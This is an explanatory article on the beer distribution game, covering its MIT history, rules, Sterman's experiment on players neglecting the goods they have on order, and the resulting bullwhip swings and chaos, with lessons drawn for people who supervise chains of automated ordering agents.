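# The beer distribution game and what it predicts for people who supervise chains of automated agents

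## What is the beer distribution game?

The beer distribution game is a role-playing exercise in which four players run the supply chain of an imaginary brewery. The factory manager brews the beer and supplies the distributor, who supplies the wholesaler, who supplies the retailer, who sells it to customers. Each week, every player decides only how many cases to order from their supplier or, at the factory, how many to brew. Beer takes weeks to arrive. Holding too much costs money, and running out costs more.

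Customers change their buying only once during the game, but orders inside the chain usually swing widely. In the best-known experiment with the game, reported in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), the MIT management scholar John Sterman found that teams spent on average ten times what a simple, well-tuned ordering rule would have cost them. Business schools use the game for teaching, and researchers use it to study how people manage a system that keeps reacting to their own earlier decisions. A computer program can play any of the four roles under the same rules, so the game is also a small model of a newer problem, in which a person supervises several automated agents whose decisions affect one another.

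### Where it came from

The game grew out of a puzzle at General Electric. Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer who had worked on feedback controls for radar antennae and gun mounts during the Second World War, joined MIT's new management school in 1956. People from General Electric told him about household-appliance plants that sometimes ran three or four shifts, then laid off half their workers a few years later. The usual explanation was the business cycle, but Forrester recalls in *The beginning of system dynamics* that he did not find it entirely convincing.

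Forrester asked how the company decided on hiring and inventory, then worked through the consequences with a pencil and a notebook, in columns for inventories, employees and orders. He applied the company's policies to one week's figures to get the next week's, and repeated this for each following week. The company's ordinary decision rules, combined with its delays, were enough to make employment swing up and down even when incoming orders stayed constant. He called the study of such systems industrial dynamics, and later system dynamics.

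Martinez-Moyano (2024), in *History of the Beer Game*, traced what happened next through the MIT group's internal memos and interviews with its members. Forrester's group first used the model in a summer course in 1958, as a class exercise with three stages. A simplified version with four stages followed in 1960, and instructions from 1961 describe the first board, with four people sitting behind stacks of blue cards for orders and orange cards for shipments. In these early versions, players didn't pay for anything and only tried to hold their inventories steady.

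The game began to include costs in 1969, and teams aimed to keep their total as low as possible. This probably did more than any other change to make the game useful for research, because a team's score could now be compared with a benchmark. The product became beer in 1973, although some versions from the late 1970s used books. Sterman wrote a standard protocol in 1984 and gave the game its present name. The System Dynamics Society began selling boards in 1992 and had sold more than 7,500 by 2004, according to *The Beer Game* by Martinez-Moyano, Rahn and Spencer. MIT Sloan now offers an online version for groups of four to 400 or more.

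### The board, the customers and the costs

Chips or pennies stand for cases of beer and move along the table towards the customer. Paper slips stand for orders and move the other way. Any two neighbouring stages have two boxes between them for slips in the mail and two for beer in transit, which create the delays.

At the start, each inventory holds 12 cases, each shipping or production box holds 4, and every order slip is for 4. Customers buy 4 cases a week, so each stage receives as much as it ships and its inventory stays constant. The game leader has everyone order 4 for the first few weeks while they learn the mechanics. In week 5, customers start buying 8 cases a week without warning, and they keep buying 8 until the end. Players expect the game to last 50 weeks, but the leader normally stops it at around week 36 so that players don't run down their stocks in anticipation of the end.

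A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and a case of unfilled orders costs $1.00 a week. The team's score is the sum over all four stages and all weeks:

Team cost = sum of ($0.50 × cases in stock + $1.00 × cases of unfilled orders)

Holding 12 cases at every stage costs the team $24 a week, so it can save money by holding less. But a shortage costs twice as much as a surplus of the same size. Each player also puts a dollar into a pot, and the team with the lowest cost wins it.

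The game is much simpler than a real supply chain. Sterman (2015) points out in *Booms, Busts, and Beer* that it has no machine breakdowns, strikes or limits on capacity. Prices never change, and each stage has one supplier and one customer, so nobody needs to stock up before a price rise or exaggerate an order to get ahead of a rival.

### One week at one stage

The standard instructions, in iSixSigma's *The Beer Distribution Game*, divide each week into five steps. Suppose that partway through the game the wholesaler has 2 cases left and no unfilled orders.

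1. Receive goods. The 4 cases in the nearest shipping box go into stock, which makes 6, and the beer in the box behind moves one place closer.
2. Fill orders. The wholesaler turns over the retailer's slip, and it reads 9. The wholesaler ships all 6 cases and still owes 3.
3. Record the result. The wholesaler writes down a backlog of 3 cases, which costs the team $3.00 this week.
4. Advance the order slips. The slip that the wholesaler wrote last week moves one box closer to the distributor. At the factory, last week's production request turns into beer in the first production box.
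5. Place an order. The wholesaler writes a number on a new slip and puts it face down in the mail.

Only the last step involves a decision. The 3 cases still owed carry over, because each week's orders to fill are the new orders plus the backlog from the week before. If the retailer orders 8 cases next week, the wholesaler will need 11 to fill its orders. Players find this hard to understand, and according to the instructions, the leader should stop the game and explain it when the retailer first runs out of beer.

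That happens in about week 8. An order spends one week in the mail, the supplier ships the beer the following week, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive, so an order placed in week 5 brings beer in week 9. (Sterman's 1987 paper gives the lag as three weeks in one passage and as at least four in another. On the standard board it is four weeks, except for the factory, which waits three.) Until week 9, therefore, a retailer who first reacts in week 5 receives 4 cases a week and must supply 8. The stock falls from 12 cases to 8, then 4, then 0, and in week 8 the retailer owes customers 4 cases. Even an immediate order of exactly the right size would have arrived too late to prevent this.

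The wait can also get longer. If the wholesaler has run out, the retailer's order goes unfilled until more beer arrives from the distributor. Only the factory has a fixed delay, because its capacity and raw materials are unlimited.

Backlogs can grow quickly under these rules. MIT News described a session with executives from a multinational firm in which one wholesaler's backlog went from 1 case to 70 in ten weeks. At $1.00 a case per week, the backlog cost the wholesaler $299 over those ten weeks. The lowest possible cost for a whole team over the entire game was $200.

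### What a player can and cannot see

Each player has a record sheet that lists their own stage's stock or backlog for every week and every order they have placed. A careful player could work out how much beer is still on its way by subtracting the beer that has arrived from the total ordered.

Each player knows little about the others. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, reading one card at a time and discarding it face down. The other players see only the orders from the stage directly below them, and only after a delay. Players may not talk to one another about any of this. The reason given in the instructions is that in real industries, a handful of factories may supply tens of thousands of shops through layers of distributors and wholesalers, and no firm can find out what all the others are doing.

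The players sit side by side, so they can still see the piles of chips at the other stages and learn from a neighbour's groans. Sterman concedes that some crosstalk is unavoidable. The main things hidden from them are customer demand and the orders that the others are placing or plan to place.

The four players share one total cost, but none of them manages it. Sterman compares this to many real situations in which an organisation splits a large problem into smaller goals for different people to pursue. Suppose a retailer who is 10 cases short orders 10 extra, then orders another 10 extra the next week because nothing has arrived. The second 10 may empty the wholesaler's stock, and the resulting cost appears on the wholesaler's sheet. The retailer's own cost comes weeks later, from holding the surplus beer, so no single record sheet shows what the decision cost the team.

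### The basic terms

System dynamics describes situations like this using the general ideas of stocks, flows, delays and feedback. The other terms in the table come from inventory management.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the game |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | A quantity that builds up or runs down over time | The 12 cases in the wholesaler's inventory at the start |
| Flow | The rate at which something enters or leaves a stock | The 4 cases a week that reach the wholesaler, and the 4 that leave |
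| Delay | The time between an action and its effect | The retailer orders in week 5 and gets the beer in week 9 |
| Feedback | A loop in which a decision changes the conditions that the decision maker later faces | The retailer's large order empties the wholesaler's shelves, so the retailer's next order takes longer to arrive |
| Supply line | Goods ordered but not yet received | 16 cases for the retailer at the start: 8 on order slips and 8 in shipping boxes |
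| Backlog | Customer orders received but not yet filled | The 3 cases that the wholesaler owed in the example above |
| Net stock | Goods on hand minus backlog | Minus 3 for that wholesaler |
| Inventory position | Net stock plus the supply line | 12 + 16 = 28 cases for the retailer at the start |
| Bullwhip effect | The growth in the variability of orders from the customer towards the factory | Customers go from 4 to 8 cases a week; in Sterman's games the factory's orders peaked at 32 on average |

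"Stock" in the general sense includes backlogs and supply lines as well as beer on a shelf, because they also build up and run down. Sterman calls net stock "effective inventory", and many later papers do the same. The supply line includes any of a player's orders that are stuck in the supplier's backlog. These orders are easy to forget because the order slip has left the mail but no beer has yet appeared on the board.

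The usual measure of the bullwhip effect is the bullwhip ratio, the variance of one stage's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. A ratio above 1 means that the stage's orders vary more than the customers' do. The ratio measures only the size of the variation, not oscillation, in which orders and stocks repeatedly overshoot and undershoot. Sterman shows by simulation that a firm can amplify a change in demand without oscillating.

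### Coupled agents and their supervisors

Ordering programs can replace the players in all four seats. The quantity the wholesaler's program orders becomes the distributor's incoming order, and the distributor's shipment becomes the wholesaler's delivery. These programs are coupled agents, meaning automated decision makers whose outputs become one another's inputs. They don't need to exchange messages or have any information about each other's existence. Coupled agents could be one-line formulas or large language models, and they could trade shares instead of beer.

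A supervisor is a person who watches automated agents and can change, stop or override their decisions. In the classic experiments, people placed the orders themselves. How far the results apply to supervisors depends a good deal on the supervisor's position in the chain of agents. A person can have three jobs in such a chain.

- Making the orders. This is the ordinary player's job, with local information and one number to choose each week.
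- Supervising one stage's agent. The supervisor sees what a player at that stage would see, plus the order that the agent proposes, and can let it through or substitute another number. The substitute is still an order. It travels up the chain with the same delays and alters the conditions to which the agent, and its neighbours, will later respond.
- Supervising the whole chain. The supervisor can compare all four stages with actual customer demand, which no player can do, and can change the agents' rules or the information they receive. In the classroom the nearest equivalent is the game leader, who knows the customer deck and can inspect every board, but who leaves the orders alone.

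Nelson Repenning, who ran the session that MIT News described, had the third job in mind when he told the executives to study the whole system they supervise before assuming that a human employee has failed.

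## What did Sterman's players do, and what did it cost them?

Sterman published his experiment in *Management Science* in 1989, after first reporting it in a 1987 working paper. He wanted to know how people's orders affected the chain and whether a simple rule could reproduce those orders. Later researchers have built simulations using his estimates of how people order.

### The players and their records

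Over four years, Sterman collected the records of 48 games with 192 players. They were undergraduate, MBA and doctoral students at MIT's Sloan School, executives from various firms who were taking short courses on computer simulation, and senior executives of a large computer company. Each session had three to eight teams with randomly assigned roles and took about 90 minutes, not counting the discussion afterwards.

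The $1 bet gave each player a chance to win about $4. Experimental economists usually want larger rewards. Sterman answered that several experiments had found that higher stakes didn't improve performance and sometimes made it worse. He added that the dollar seemed to motivate people strongly.

The players kept their records by hand and made mistakes. Sterman checked every game against a computer model of the board and threw out any in which even one stage's figures were off by more than a few cases a week for more than a few weeks. That left only 11 games, with 44 players.

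That is less than a quarter of the games. The discarded games were slightly more likely to have the largest swings and highest costs, so the results below probably understate how badly a typical team did, though Sterman thought the effect was modest. A bigger limitation is that the four players on a team keep reacting to one another, so for anything measured per team the sample is 11 teams rather than 44 players.

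### A shortage, then a glut

Nearly every game went wrong in much the same way, even though customers bought a constant 8 cases a week from week 5 on. The retailer's stock fell first, followed by the wholesaler's, the distributor's and the factory's. Players ordered more as their stock fell, but the beer didn't arrive in time. At its worst, usually between weeks 20 and 25, the average stage was 35 cases behind on its orders. When the beer did arrive, stock climbed well past the initial 12 cases to an average peak of 40 between weeks 25 and 30, and players slashed their orders, often to zero for long periods.

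The table gives averages over the 11 games, with bullwhip ratios calculated from the average variances.

| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weekly order (cases) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Week of the highest order | 5 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 20 |
| Variance of orders | 1.6 | 13 | 23 | 45 | 72 |
| Bullwhip ratio | 1 | 8 | 14 | 28 | 45 |
| Largest backlog (cases) | – | 25 | 46 | 45 | 23 |
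| Largest stock (cases) | – | 20 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Cost | – | $383 | $635 | $630 | $380 |
| Benchmark cost | – | $46 | $50 | $54 | $54 |

Sterman found that the variance of the factory's orders was 5.5 times that of the retailer's orders. It was about 45 times the variance of customers' purchases. The largest single increase, a factor of 8, came at the retailer, although retailers were the only players who could see what customers were buying. This is partly because customer demand changed only once, so its variance was tiny and even a moderate overreaction produced a large ratio.

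The working paper gives a different figure for the amplification, 700%, because factory orders rose by 28 cases (from 4 to 32) after customers raised theirs by 4. In *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, Sterman gives a factor of four, which is probably the factory's peak of 32 divided by the customers' 8.

Orders also peaked later towards the factory, but not at every step. Orders from retailers and wholesalers peaked in week 16, and those from distributors and factories peaked four or five weeks later. Given the delays, each stage's orders should have peaked after those of the stage it supplied. Sterman suspected that players were using information from outside their own stage. A factory manager, for example, could see the distributor's pile of chips shrinking and order more before the distributor's order slips arrived.

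The swings had an average period of 21 weeks, apparently measured as the time a stage took to return to its initial stock. Play ended in week 36, so there was time for little more than one large swing. The records can't show whether the swings would have died away if the same people had kept playing.

### The bill

The average team ran up $2,028 in costs. Sterman's benchmark, the lowest cost he could reach by simulating the game with a simple ordering rule, was $204.

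The two middle stages did worst. Wholesalers spent nearly 13 times their benchmark and distributors nearly 12 times. In the worst week of the game, an average wholesaler was 46 cases behind and paid $46 for it, almost as much as the benchmark wholesaler paid for the whole game. The factory spent 7 times its benchmark. Its delay was shorter and never varied, so it could correct its stock faster and more reliably than the others. The retailer spent about 8 times its benchmark, and probably benefited from customers who bought the same amount every week.

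### A rule for ordering

Nobody can easily calculate the best possible orders, even with the whole board in view. Sterman therefore assumed that players did something simpler: start from what they expected to sell, then adjust up or down. Psychologists call this anchoring and adjustment. The formula is:

Order = max(0, expected demand + alpha × (S′ − stock − beta × supply line))

The terms are easiest to follow from left to right.

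- **max(0, …)** rules out negative orders. A player with far too much beer can order nothing but can't send any back.
- **Expected demand** is the player's forecast of the next incoming order. A fourth number, theta, controls how quickly the forecast follows recent orders. Each week the new forecast is theta × the latest incoming order + (1 − theta) × the old forecast. With theta at 0 the forecast never changes, and with theta at 1 it equals the latest order.
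- **Alpha** is the stock-adjustment rate, the fraction of a perceived shortfall that the player orders each week. At 0.5, a player who feels 20 cases short orders 10 more than expected demand.
- **S′** is the target. It combines the stock that the player wants on hand with beta times the supply line that the player wants.
- **Stock** means net stock, so a backlog makes the shortfall larger.
- **Beta** is the supply-line weight, the fraction of the supply line that the player takes into account. At 1, a case on order counts as much as a case on the shelf. At 0, the player in effect forgets an order until the beer turns up.

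The formula uses only information that a player has, or could work out, at their own stage. Sterman claimed that low stock or a large backlog pushes players to order more, and that the formula describes how strongly. He did not suppose that players calculated their orders with it.

To fit the ordering rule to each player, Sterman had a computer try combinations of its four numbers, in steps of 0.05 for alpha and beta and of one case for S′. He chose the combination that gave the smallest sum of squared errors between the predicted orders and the real ones.

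The formula was crude but fit well. On average it explained 71% of the variance in a player's orders, with a median of 76%, and it explained less than half for only 6 of the 44 players. It was typically off by about 3 cases a week. Sterman had already tried the same kind of rule on a task in which one person at a time set investment in a simulated economy, where it explained 85% of the variance.

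Those predictions begin each week from the player's real stock and supply line, so an error one week does not carry into the next. Sterman also ran a harder test, in which the fitted rules played whole games by themselves. The simulated costs were about the right size, but they accounted for only 40% of the variation in the real ones. The rule is therefore better at describing how a person orders than at predicting a particular person's costs. The simulated players also did about 5% better than the people they were modeled on, because people changed their orders from week to week in ways that the formula did not.

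Sterman later printed the orders and stocks from four real games and one simulation, and asked readers to identify the simulation. It used the average player's numbers plus a little random noise.

### How the players' numbers compare with the benchmark

| | Players' average | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Theta (speed of forecast updating) | 0.36 | 0 |
| Alpha (stock-adjustment rate) | 0.26 | 1 |
| Beta (supply-line weight) | 0.34 | 1 |
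| S′ (target, in cases) | 17 | 28 (20 for the factory) |

The players' averages are the same in the 1987 working paper and in Sterman's later account of the published article. The simulation study *The Effect of Semi-Rational Supply Chain Members on the Decision Parameters* uses matching figures and expresses alpha as an adjustment time of 3.85 weeks (1/0.26).

Beta is the number that matters most for Sterman's argument. Only 5 of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of their supply line, and only 11 counted more than half. Nine had an estimate of exactly zero. (Four more had no beta at all. Their alpha was zero, meaning that they ordered roughly what they expected to sell and never corrected their stock, so the supply line dropped out of the formula.)

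With the average values, an extra case on the shelf lowers the next order by 0.26 of a case. An extra case on order lowers it by 0.26 × 0.34, or about 0.09. Suppose a wholesaler owes 20 cases, has 60 on order and expects to sell 10 a week. The 60 cases are enough to clear the backlog and cover three weeks of sales, with 10 left over, so this week's order should be smaller than usual. The average player's formula gives:

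10 + 0.26 × (17 + 20 − 0.34 × 60) = about 14 cases

Sterman found the benchmark values by simulating the game with many combinations of the four numbers and keeping the cheapest combination. All four stages had to use the same numbers, except for the factory's target. A better method might cost less than $204, so the benchmark is an upper bound on the lowest possible cost.

The target of 28 makes sense once customers have settled at 8 cases a week. Theta is 0, so the forecast is still 4. A retailer about to order already has three weeks' worth, or 24 cases, on order. If its net stock is zero, the formula gives 4 + 28 − 0 − 24 = 8. The retailer then orders exactly what customers buy and has no costs, because it has no inventory or backlog.

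The benchmark is a little unfair to the players because Sterman found its target by running the game with the real customer orders. He describes it as subject to the same limits on information as the players, which is true only of its weekly decisions. A player in week 6 couldn't know that demand would stay at 8, and one who thought it might reach 12 would have wanted a higher target. Hindsight therefore explains some of the tenfold gap, but it can't explain most of it. A team that somehow kept the initial 12 cases at every stage for all 36 weeks, a very cautious way to run the chain, would have paid $864, and the average team paid more than twice that.

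The benchmark also assumes that all four stages follow it. In one set of simulations in *Results of a beer game experiment*, Edali and Yasarcan (2016) gave a single stage the benchmark values and the other three the averages that Sterman had estimated from his players. They found that the "rational" manager could end up with higher costs than a "semirational" one would have had in the same seat. Setting alpha and beta to 1 may therefore be good advice for a team without necessarily being good advice for one member of it.

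### Where the target came from

The players had neither the time nor the information to work out an ideal stock level. Sterman guessed that they would instead aim for the stock they started with, 12 cases.

The fitting procedure doesn't reveal a player's desired stock directly, because S′ mixes it with the desired supply line. But a player who ignores the supply line completely has a beta of zero, and for that player S′ is simply the desired stock. Sterman drew a straight line through the estimates for the 40 players who had a beta:

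S′ = 13.9 + 8.4 × beta

At a beta of zero, the line gives a desired stock of about 14 cases, which is statistically indistinguishable from the initial 12. This fits the idea that players anchored on their initial stock, but doesn't prove it. Shortages cost twice as much as surpluses, so a player who only wanted a modest cushion against shortages might have picked a similar number. A more convincing test would start teams with different stocks and see whether their targets changed.

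The 8.4 in the same equation is an estimate of how many cases players wanted on order. Sterman calculated that they needed at least 16, four for each week of a four-week delay, and concluded that players underestimated the delay. The requirement falls to 12 if it excludes the order the player is about to write, but that is still more than 8.4. However, the equation accounts for only 9% of the variation in the players' targets, and the 8.4 is significant only at the 10% level. The low values of beta are much better evidence that players neglected the supply line.

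### Two factories

Teams named their own breweries. Sterman picked the factory managers at two of them, Grizzly and Suds, to show how much the ordering rule matters.

Grizzly's factory manager had an alpha of 0.65 and a beta of 0. Around week 15 the distributor began to order much more, and the factory ran out of beer. The manager ordered about two-thirds of the shortfall. New beer took three weeks to arrive, so the manager saw no improvement the following week and ordered two-thirds of the shortfall again. If the factory was 40 cases short and nothing else changed, the manager would order 26 extra cases a week for three weeks, or 78 in total.

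The factory manager's orders reached 50 cases in weeks 18 and 19, just as the backlog was at its largest. The distributor had never ordered more than 20. From the initial 4 cases, the distributor's orders had risen by 16 and the factory's by 46, an amplification of about 290%. When all the beer arrived, the factory's stock rose to 69 cases. By then the distributor had too much beer as well, and after week 25 it ordered only about 5 cases a week, so the factory had almost 14 weeks' supply and no way to get rid of it.

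The manager at Suds had a harder job, because the Suds distributor's orders rose to 50 cases in week 20. This manager had an alpha of 0.35 and an estimated beta of 1.05, which amounts to counting the whole supply line. With the same gap of 40 cases, such a player orders 14 extra in the first week. Those 14 count towards the target, so the gap falls to 26, and the player orders about 9 extra the next week and 6 the week after. The extra amounts total 29 cases over the three weeks, and they shrink each week even though no new beer has arrived.

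The Suds manager's orders therefore peaked and began to fall before the backlog was at its worst. The amplification was 85%, meaning the factory's orders rose by less than the distributor's, to a peak of roughly 43 cases. Almost everywhere else in the experiment, swings in orders grew as they passed up the chain, but this manager made the swing smaller with the same board and the same kind of record sheet.

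The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of beta, because the two managers also differed in alpha. The Suds manager counted what was on its way, but also corrected less of any shortage each week, and a Grizzly manager with an alpha of 0.35 would have done less damage. But a player who counts the whole supply line doesn't need to be cautious. With alpha and beta both at their benchmark value of 1, the player orders all 40 missing cases in the first week, counts them as on their way, and orders nothing extra in the second.

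## Why does ignoring goods on order make a chain swing?

Sterman illustrates the problem with a hungry customer in a restaurant. He orders dinner, then orders another each time the waiter passes because he is still hungry. By the time the first plate arrives, several more dinners are on their way. Sterman contrasts this with hammering a nail. "If it still sticks out, hit it again" is the same kind of rule, but it works well because each blow moves the nail immediately.

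Few people would do this in a restaurant, but many beer game players do something close to it. Nelson Repenning told MIT News that they order "as if the last order had disappeared", which he considers the core reason the game is so unstable.

### One stage, worked by hand

In a simple example, a single stage has 12 cases in stock and three orders of 4 cases on their way, one due each week. New orders take three weeks to arrive. From week 1, customers want 8 cases a week, and the player knows this will continue. The player uses Sterman's ordering rule with an alpha of 0.5, which means ordering the expected 8 cases plus half of any perceived shortfall. The supplier always has enough beer.

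In the first version, the player ignores the supply line (beta is 0) and aims for 12 cases in stock. In the second, the player counts all of it (beta is 1) and aims for 28 cases: 12 in stock and 16 on order, since two weekly orders of 8 are still on their way whenever the player places a new one.

| Week | Stock, beta 0 | Order, beta 0 | Stock, beta 1 | Order, beta 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 14 |
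| 2 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 11 |
| 3 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 13 | 6 | 8.75 |
| 5 | 6 | 11 | 9 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 12 | 8 | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| 7 | 17 | 5.5 | 11.3 | 8.1 |
| 8 | 20 | 4 | 11.6 | 8.0 |
| 9 | 20 | 4 | 11.8 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 5.25 | 11.9 | 8.0 |
| 12 | 9.5 | 9.25 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 14 | 6 | 11 | 12.0 | 8.0 |

The stock falls to 0 in both versions, because nothing ordered in week 1 can arrive before week 4. After that they differ.

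In weeks 1 to 3, the player who ignores the supply line orders 2, 4 and 6 cases more than customers are buying. Those 12 extra cases are exactly enough to restore the stock. But none of them have arrived by week 3, so the shelf is empty and the player orders another 5 extra in week 4 and 3 in week 5. Those 8 unnecessary cases account for the whole overshoot, from 12 to 20. The player then makes the same mistake in reverse, cutting orders after the earlier cuts have done enough, and the stock drops to 6.

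The player who counts the supply line also orders 12 extra cases, but then stops ordering extra. In week 1, the player has 8 cases in stock and 8 on order, 12 short of the target, and orders 6 extra. In week 2, stock falls to 4 but 18 cases are on order, so the shortfall shrinks to 6 and the player orders only 11 cases.

The timing of the orders distinguishes the two kinds of player better than the size, since both players' largest order is 14 cases. A player who counts the supply line starts to cut orders while the stock is still falling, which could easily look like a mistake to a supervisor who sees only the stock.

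Counting the supply line also requires a higher target. If the second player had kept the target of 12, the stage would have settled at 12 − 16 = −4, a permanent backlog. Bosch Pagans, Strozzi and Zaldívar Comenges (2005), in *Beer Game Order Policy Optimization Using Genetic Algorithms*, searched by computer for the alpha and beta that would minimize a four-stage chain's costs, but fixed the target at 17. In their model a stage has about 24 cases on order once demand settles at 8, so a beta of 1 would leave it about 7 cases behind forever. When all four stages had to share one rule, the search ended with a beta of only 0.016. Because the search could not raise the target to offset a higher beta, this result is not evidence that ignoring the supply line is wise.

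### When do the swings grow?

In the first version of the example, the swings shrink: the stock peaks 8 cases above its target and then bottoms out 6 below. With a high enough alpha, the swings would grow instead, and a little algebra gives the threshold.

Let x be the stock minus its target. Each week the stock changes by the beer that arrives minus the 8 cases that customers buy. The beer that arrives is the order from three weeks ago, which was 8 − alpha × x, using the x of that week. The 8s cancel:

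x(t) = x(t−1) − alpha × x(t−3)

The player is therefore always correcting a gap that is three weeks out of date. At the border between swings that shrink and swings that grow, x is a wave of constant height, so we can try x(t) = cos(ωt), where ω is the angle the wave covers in a week. Its change from one week to the next is −2 sin(ω/2) × sin(ω(t − ½)), which must equal −alpha × cos(ω(t − 3)) for the equation to hold.

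Both sides are waves. They line up in time only if 2.5ω is a quarter of a cycle, or π/2, so ω = π/5 and one full cycle takes ten weeks. They have the same height only if

alpha = 2 sin(π/10) = 2 cos(2π/5) ≈ 0.62

Above that value, each swing is larger than the last. The Grizzly factory manager, with an alpha of 0.65, a beta of 0 and a three-week delay, was just above it. Another factory manager in Sterman's records, with an alpha of 0.8 and a beta of 0, was well above it.

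For a delay of L weeks, the same steps give a limit of 2 sin(π/(4L − 2)) and a cycle of 4L − 2 weeks.

| Weeks until an order arrives | Highest stable alpha when beta is 0 | Length of the cycle at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2 weeks |
| 2 | 1.00 | 6 weeks |
| 3 | 0.62 | 10 weeks |
| 4 | 0.45 | 14 weeks |
| 5 | 0.35 | 18 weeks |
| 7 | 0.24 | 26 weeks |

The limit falls quickly as the delay grows. An ordering program with an alpha of 0.5 and a beta of 0 is stable when beer takes three weeks to arrive but unstable when it takes four. A slower supplier can therefore make the chain unstable even if nobody changes the program. In the beer game, deliveries slow down whenever a supplier runs out. With a seven-week delay, even the players' average alpha of 0.26 would be too high for someone who ignored the whole supply line.

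Most players counted some of it, and this helps a good deal. For any beta, the three-week equation becomes:

x(t) = (1 − alpha × beta) × x(t−1) − alpha × (1 − beta) × x(t−3)

When beta is 1, the old gap drops out of the equation, leaving x(t) = (1 − alpha) × x(t−1). The length of the delay then no longer matters, and the stock returns to its target without overshooting for any alpha up to 1. A beta of about 0.3 is enough to stop the swings from growing at any alpha up to 1, though they can still be large and expensive before they fade.

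### What stops them

The equations so far allow negative orders, but the game doesn't. If orders can be negative, the same stage with an alpha of 0.8 and a beta of 0 has stock that goes 12 cases below its target, then 16 above, 22 below and 33 above, and so on without end. To sustain these swings, the player would have to send beer back.

Because orders can't go below zero, a player with surplus stock can only wait while customers buy it at a steady 8 cases a week. This limit keeps the swings from growing forever, but the stock still settles into a cycle of about ten weeks, running from about 3 cases of backlog to 33 cases on hand.

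### Why a perfect player also orders too much, once

Some overshoot in orders is justified. In the worked example, the ideal player has an alpha and a beta of 1, and orders 20 cases in week 1 and 8 every week after that. The extra 12 cases in week 1 replace the beer the stage loses during the three weeks before a new order can arrive. A player who ordered exactly what customers bought would avoid the surge, but the stock would stay at 0.

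In the standard game, a retailer waits four weeks for deliveries. A retailer who ordered only what customers ordered would stay 4 cases behind permanently, so even one who wants no stock has to order 4 extra cases at some point.

Sterman shows the same thing with a simulated manufacturer that makes 10,000 units a week, takes eight weeks to make them and tries to hold four weeks of sales in stock. When customers suddenly want 20% more, the firm has to replace the stock it loses, add more to match the higher sales, and keep more units in production. Weekly production starts peak at 42% above the old level, about twice the rise in demand, then settle at 20% above it. They don't oscillate, because the simulated managers count everything already in production. Sterman says that production must overshoot "no matter how smart" the managers are, which is true unless the firm is willing to let its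 stock fall.

He found a similar surge in the best possible play of his one-person investment game. In *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (1989), the ideal response to a permanent rise in demand raises orders from 50 units a period to a peak of 260 and brings the economy back into balance after five periods. The 49 players' orders peaked at an average of 629, and only four players restored the balance before the game ended.

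Many people don't expect the justified surge in production either. Linda Booth Sweeney and Sterman asked 225 MIT graduate students to draw a firm's production after its orders rise from 10,000 to 11,000 a week, given that production takes four weeks to respond. The firm loses 4,000 units from stock while it waits, so it must later make 4,000 more than it sells, for example by producing 12,000 a week for four weeks. Only 44% of the students drew production rising above orders. Most of the others drew it climbing to 11,000 and staying there, which would never refill the stock.

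Someone who believes this might treat any surge in an automated agent's orders as a fault and block it. The agent would then need to order the missing beer later, or customers would have to wait.

### From one stage to four

One stage's orders are the next stage's demand, so each supplier faces a larger disturbance than its customer did. Suppose all four stages start as in the worked example, close any gap at once, count the whole supply line and know that customers will settle at 8 cases a week. The retailer orders 20 cases for one week. The wholesaler has to replace the retailer's 12 extra cases and also needs 12 for itself, so it orders 32. The distributor orders 44 and the factory brews 56. Each stage returns to ordering 8 the week after its large order.

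This is a large disturbance at the factory, but each stage only adds the same 12 cases. When players ignore the supply line, each stage can multiply the disturbance. If demand at the stage with an alpha of 0.5 and a beta of 0 rises and falls by 1 case over an eleven-week cycle, and its forecast stays at the average, its orders eventually rise and fall by about 5 cases. A second stage of the same kind would turn those 5 into about 25, as long as no order fell to zero and no supplier ran out of stock.

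The effect is so strong because eleven weeks is close to the stage's own cycle, so each new wave enlarges the last, like well-timed pushes on a swing. A similar stage below it would also produce waves of roughly that length. With a beta of 1, the same stage would shrink the wave to about 0.8 of a case.

Real games end before waves can grow this large, and most players are less extreme. A single stage with Sterman's average alpha and beta and a constant four-week delay would settle down quickly on its own. But if its incoming orders rose and fell in a 21-week cycle, it would pass on swings about 18% larger, even with a fixed forecast. A supervisor could therefore test each of the four agents alone against steady demand, find them all stable, and still have a chain in which swings grow from stage to stage. The swings grow even more when forecasts follow recent orders.

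### Cycles and chaos

Sterman's games were too short to show where the players' habits would have led, but researchers could run the fitted ordering rules on a computer for much longer. According to Bosch Pagans and colleagues, Erik Mosekilde and Erik Larsen were the first to show, in 1988, that a version of the beer game model could produce deterministic chaos, in which behaviour never repeats even though nothing in the model is random, and tiny differences at the start become large ones.

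That year, in *Experimental Evidence of Deterministic Chaos in Human Decision Making Behavior*, Sterman, Mosekilde and Larsen simulated chains using rules estimated from players' decisions. Some chains settled down and some repeated the same cycle. Others were quasiperiodic, combining cycles that never line up exactly the same way again, and others were chaotic. Larsen, Morecroft and Thomsen (1999), in *Complex behaviour in a production–distribution model*, found all of these unstable patterns with realistic settings, as well as "hyperchaos", in which small differences grow in more than one direction at once. They also found that a chain's operating costs depended on its pattern.

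Part of the explanation is that orders can't fall below zero. Mosekilde and Laugesen (2007), in *Nonlinear dynamic phenomena in the beer model*, point out that the model is linear except where it stops a quantity from becoming negative. An unstable chain's swings, which would keep growing without those limits, grow until they hit one, get cut off and start to grow again from a slightly different place. Mosekilde and Laugesen showed that a small change in the settings can take the model directly from a regular cycle to chaos.

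Safe settings can also be very hard to identify. Mosekilde, Larsen and Sterman, in *Coping with Complexity*, found that the boundary between stable and unstable settings is fractal, meaning that it stays intricate at any scale. In some regions, every setting has others arbitrarily close to it that produce a different kind of behaviour. Bosch Pagans and colleagues had a related problem when they searched for the cheapest shared rule. Many other local minima surrounded the best one they found, and a small change in the rule could change the cost greatly.

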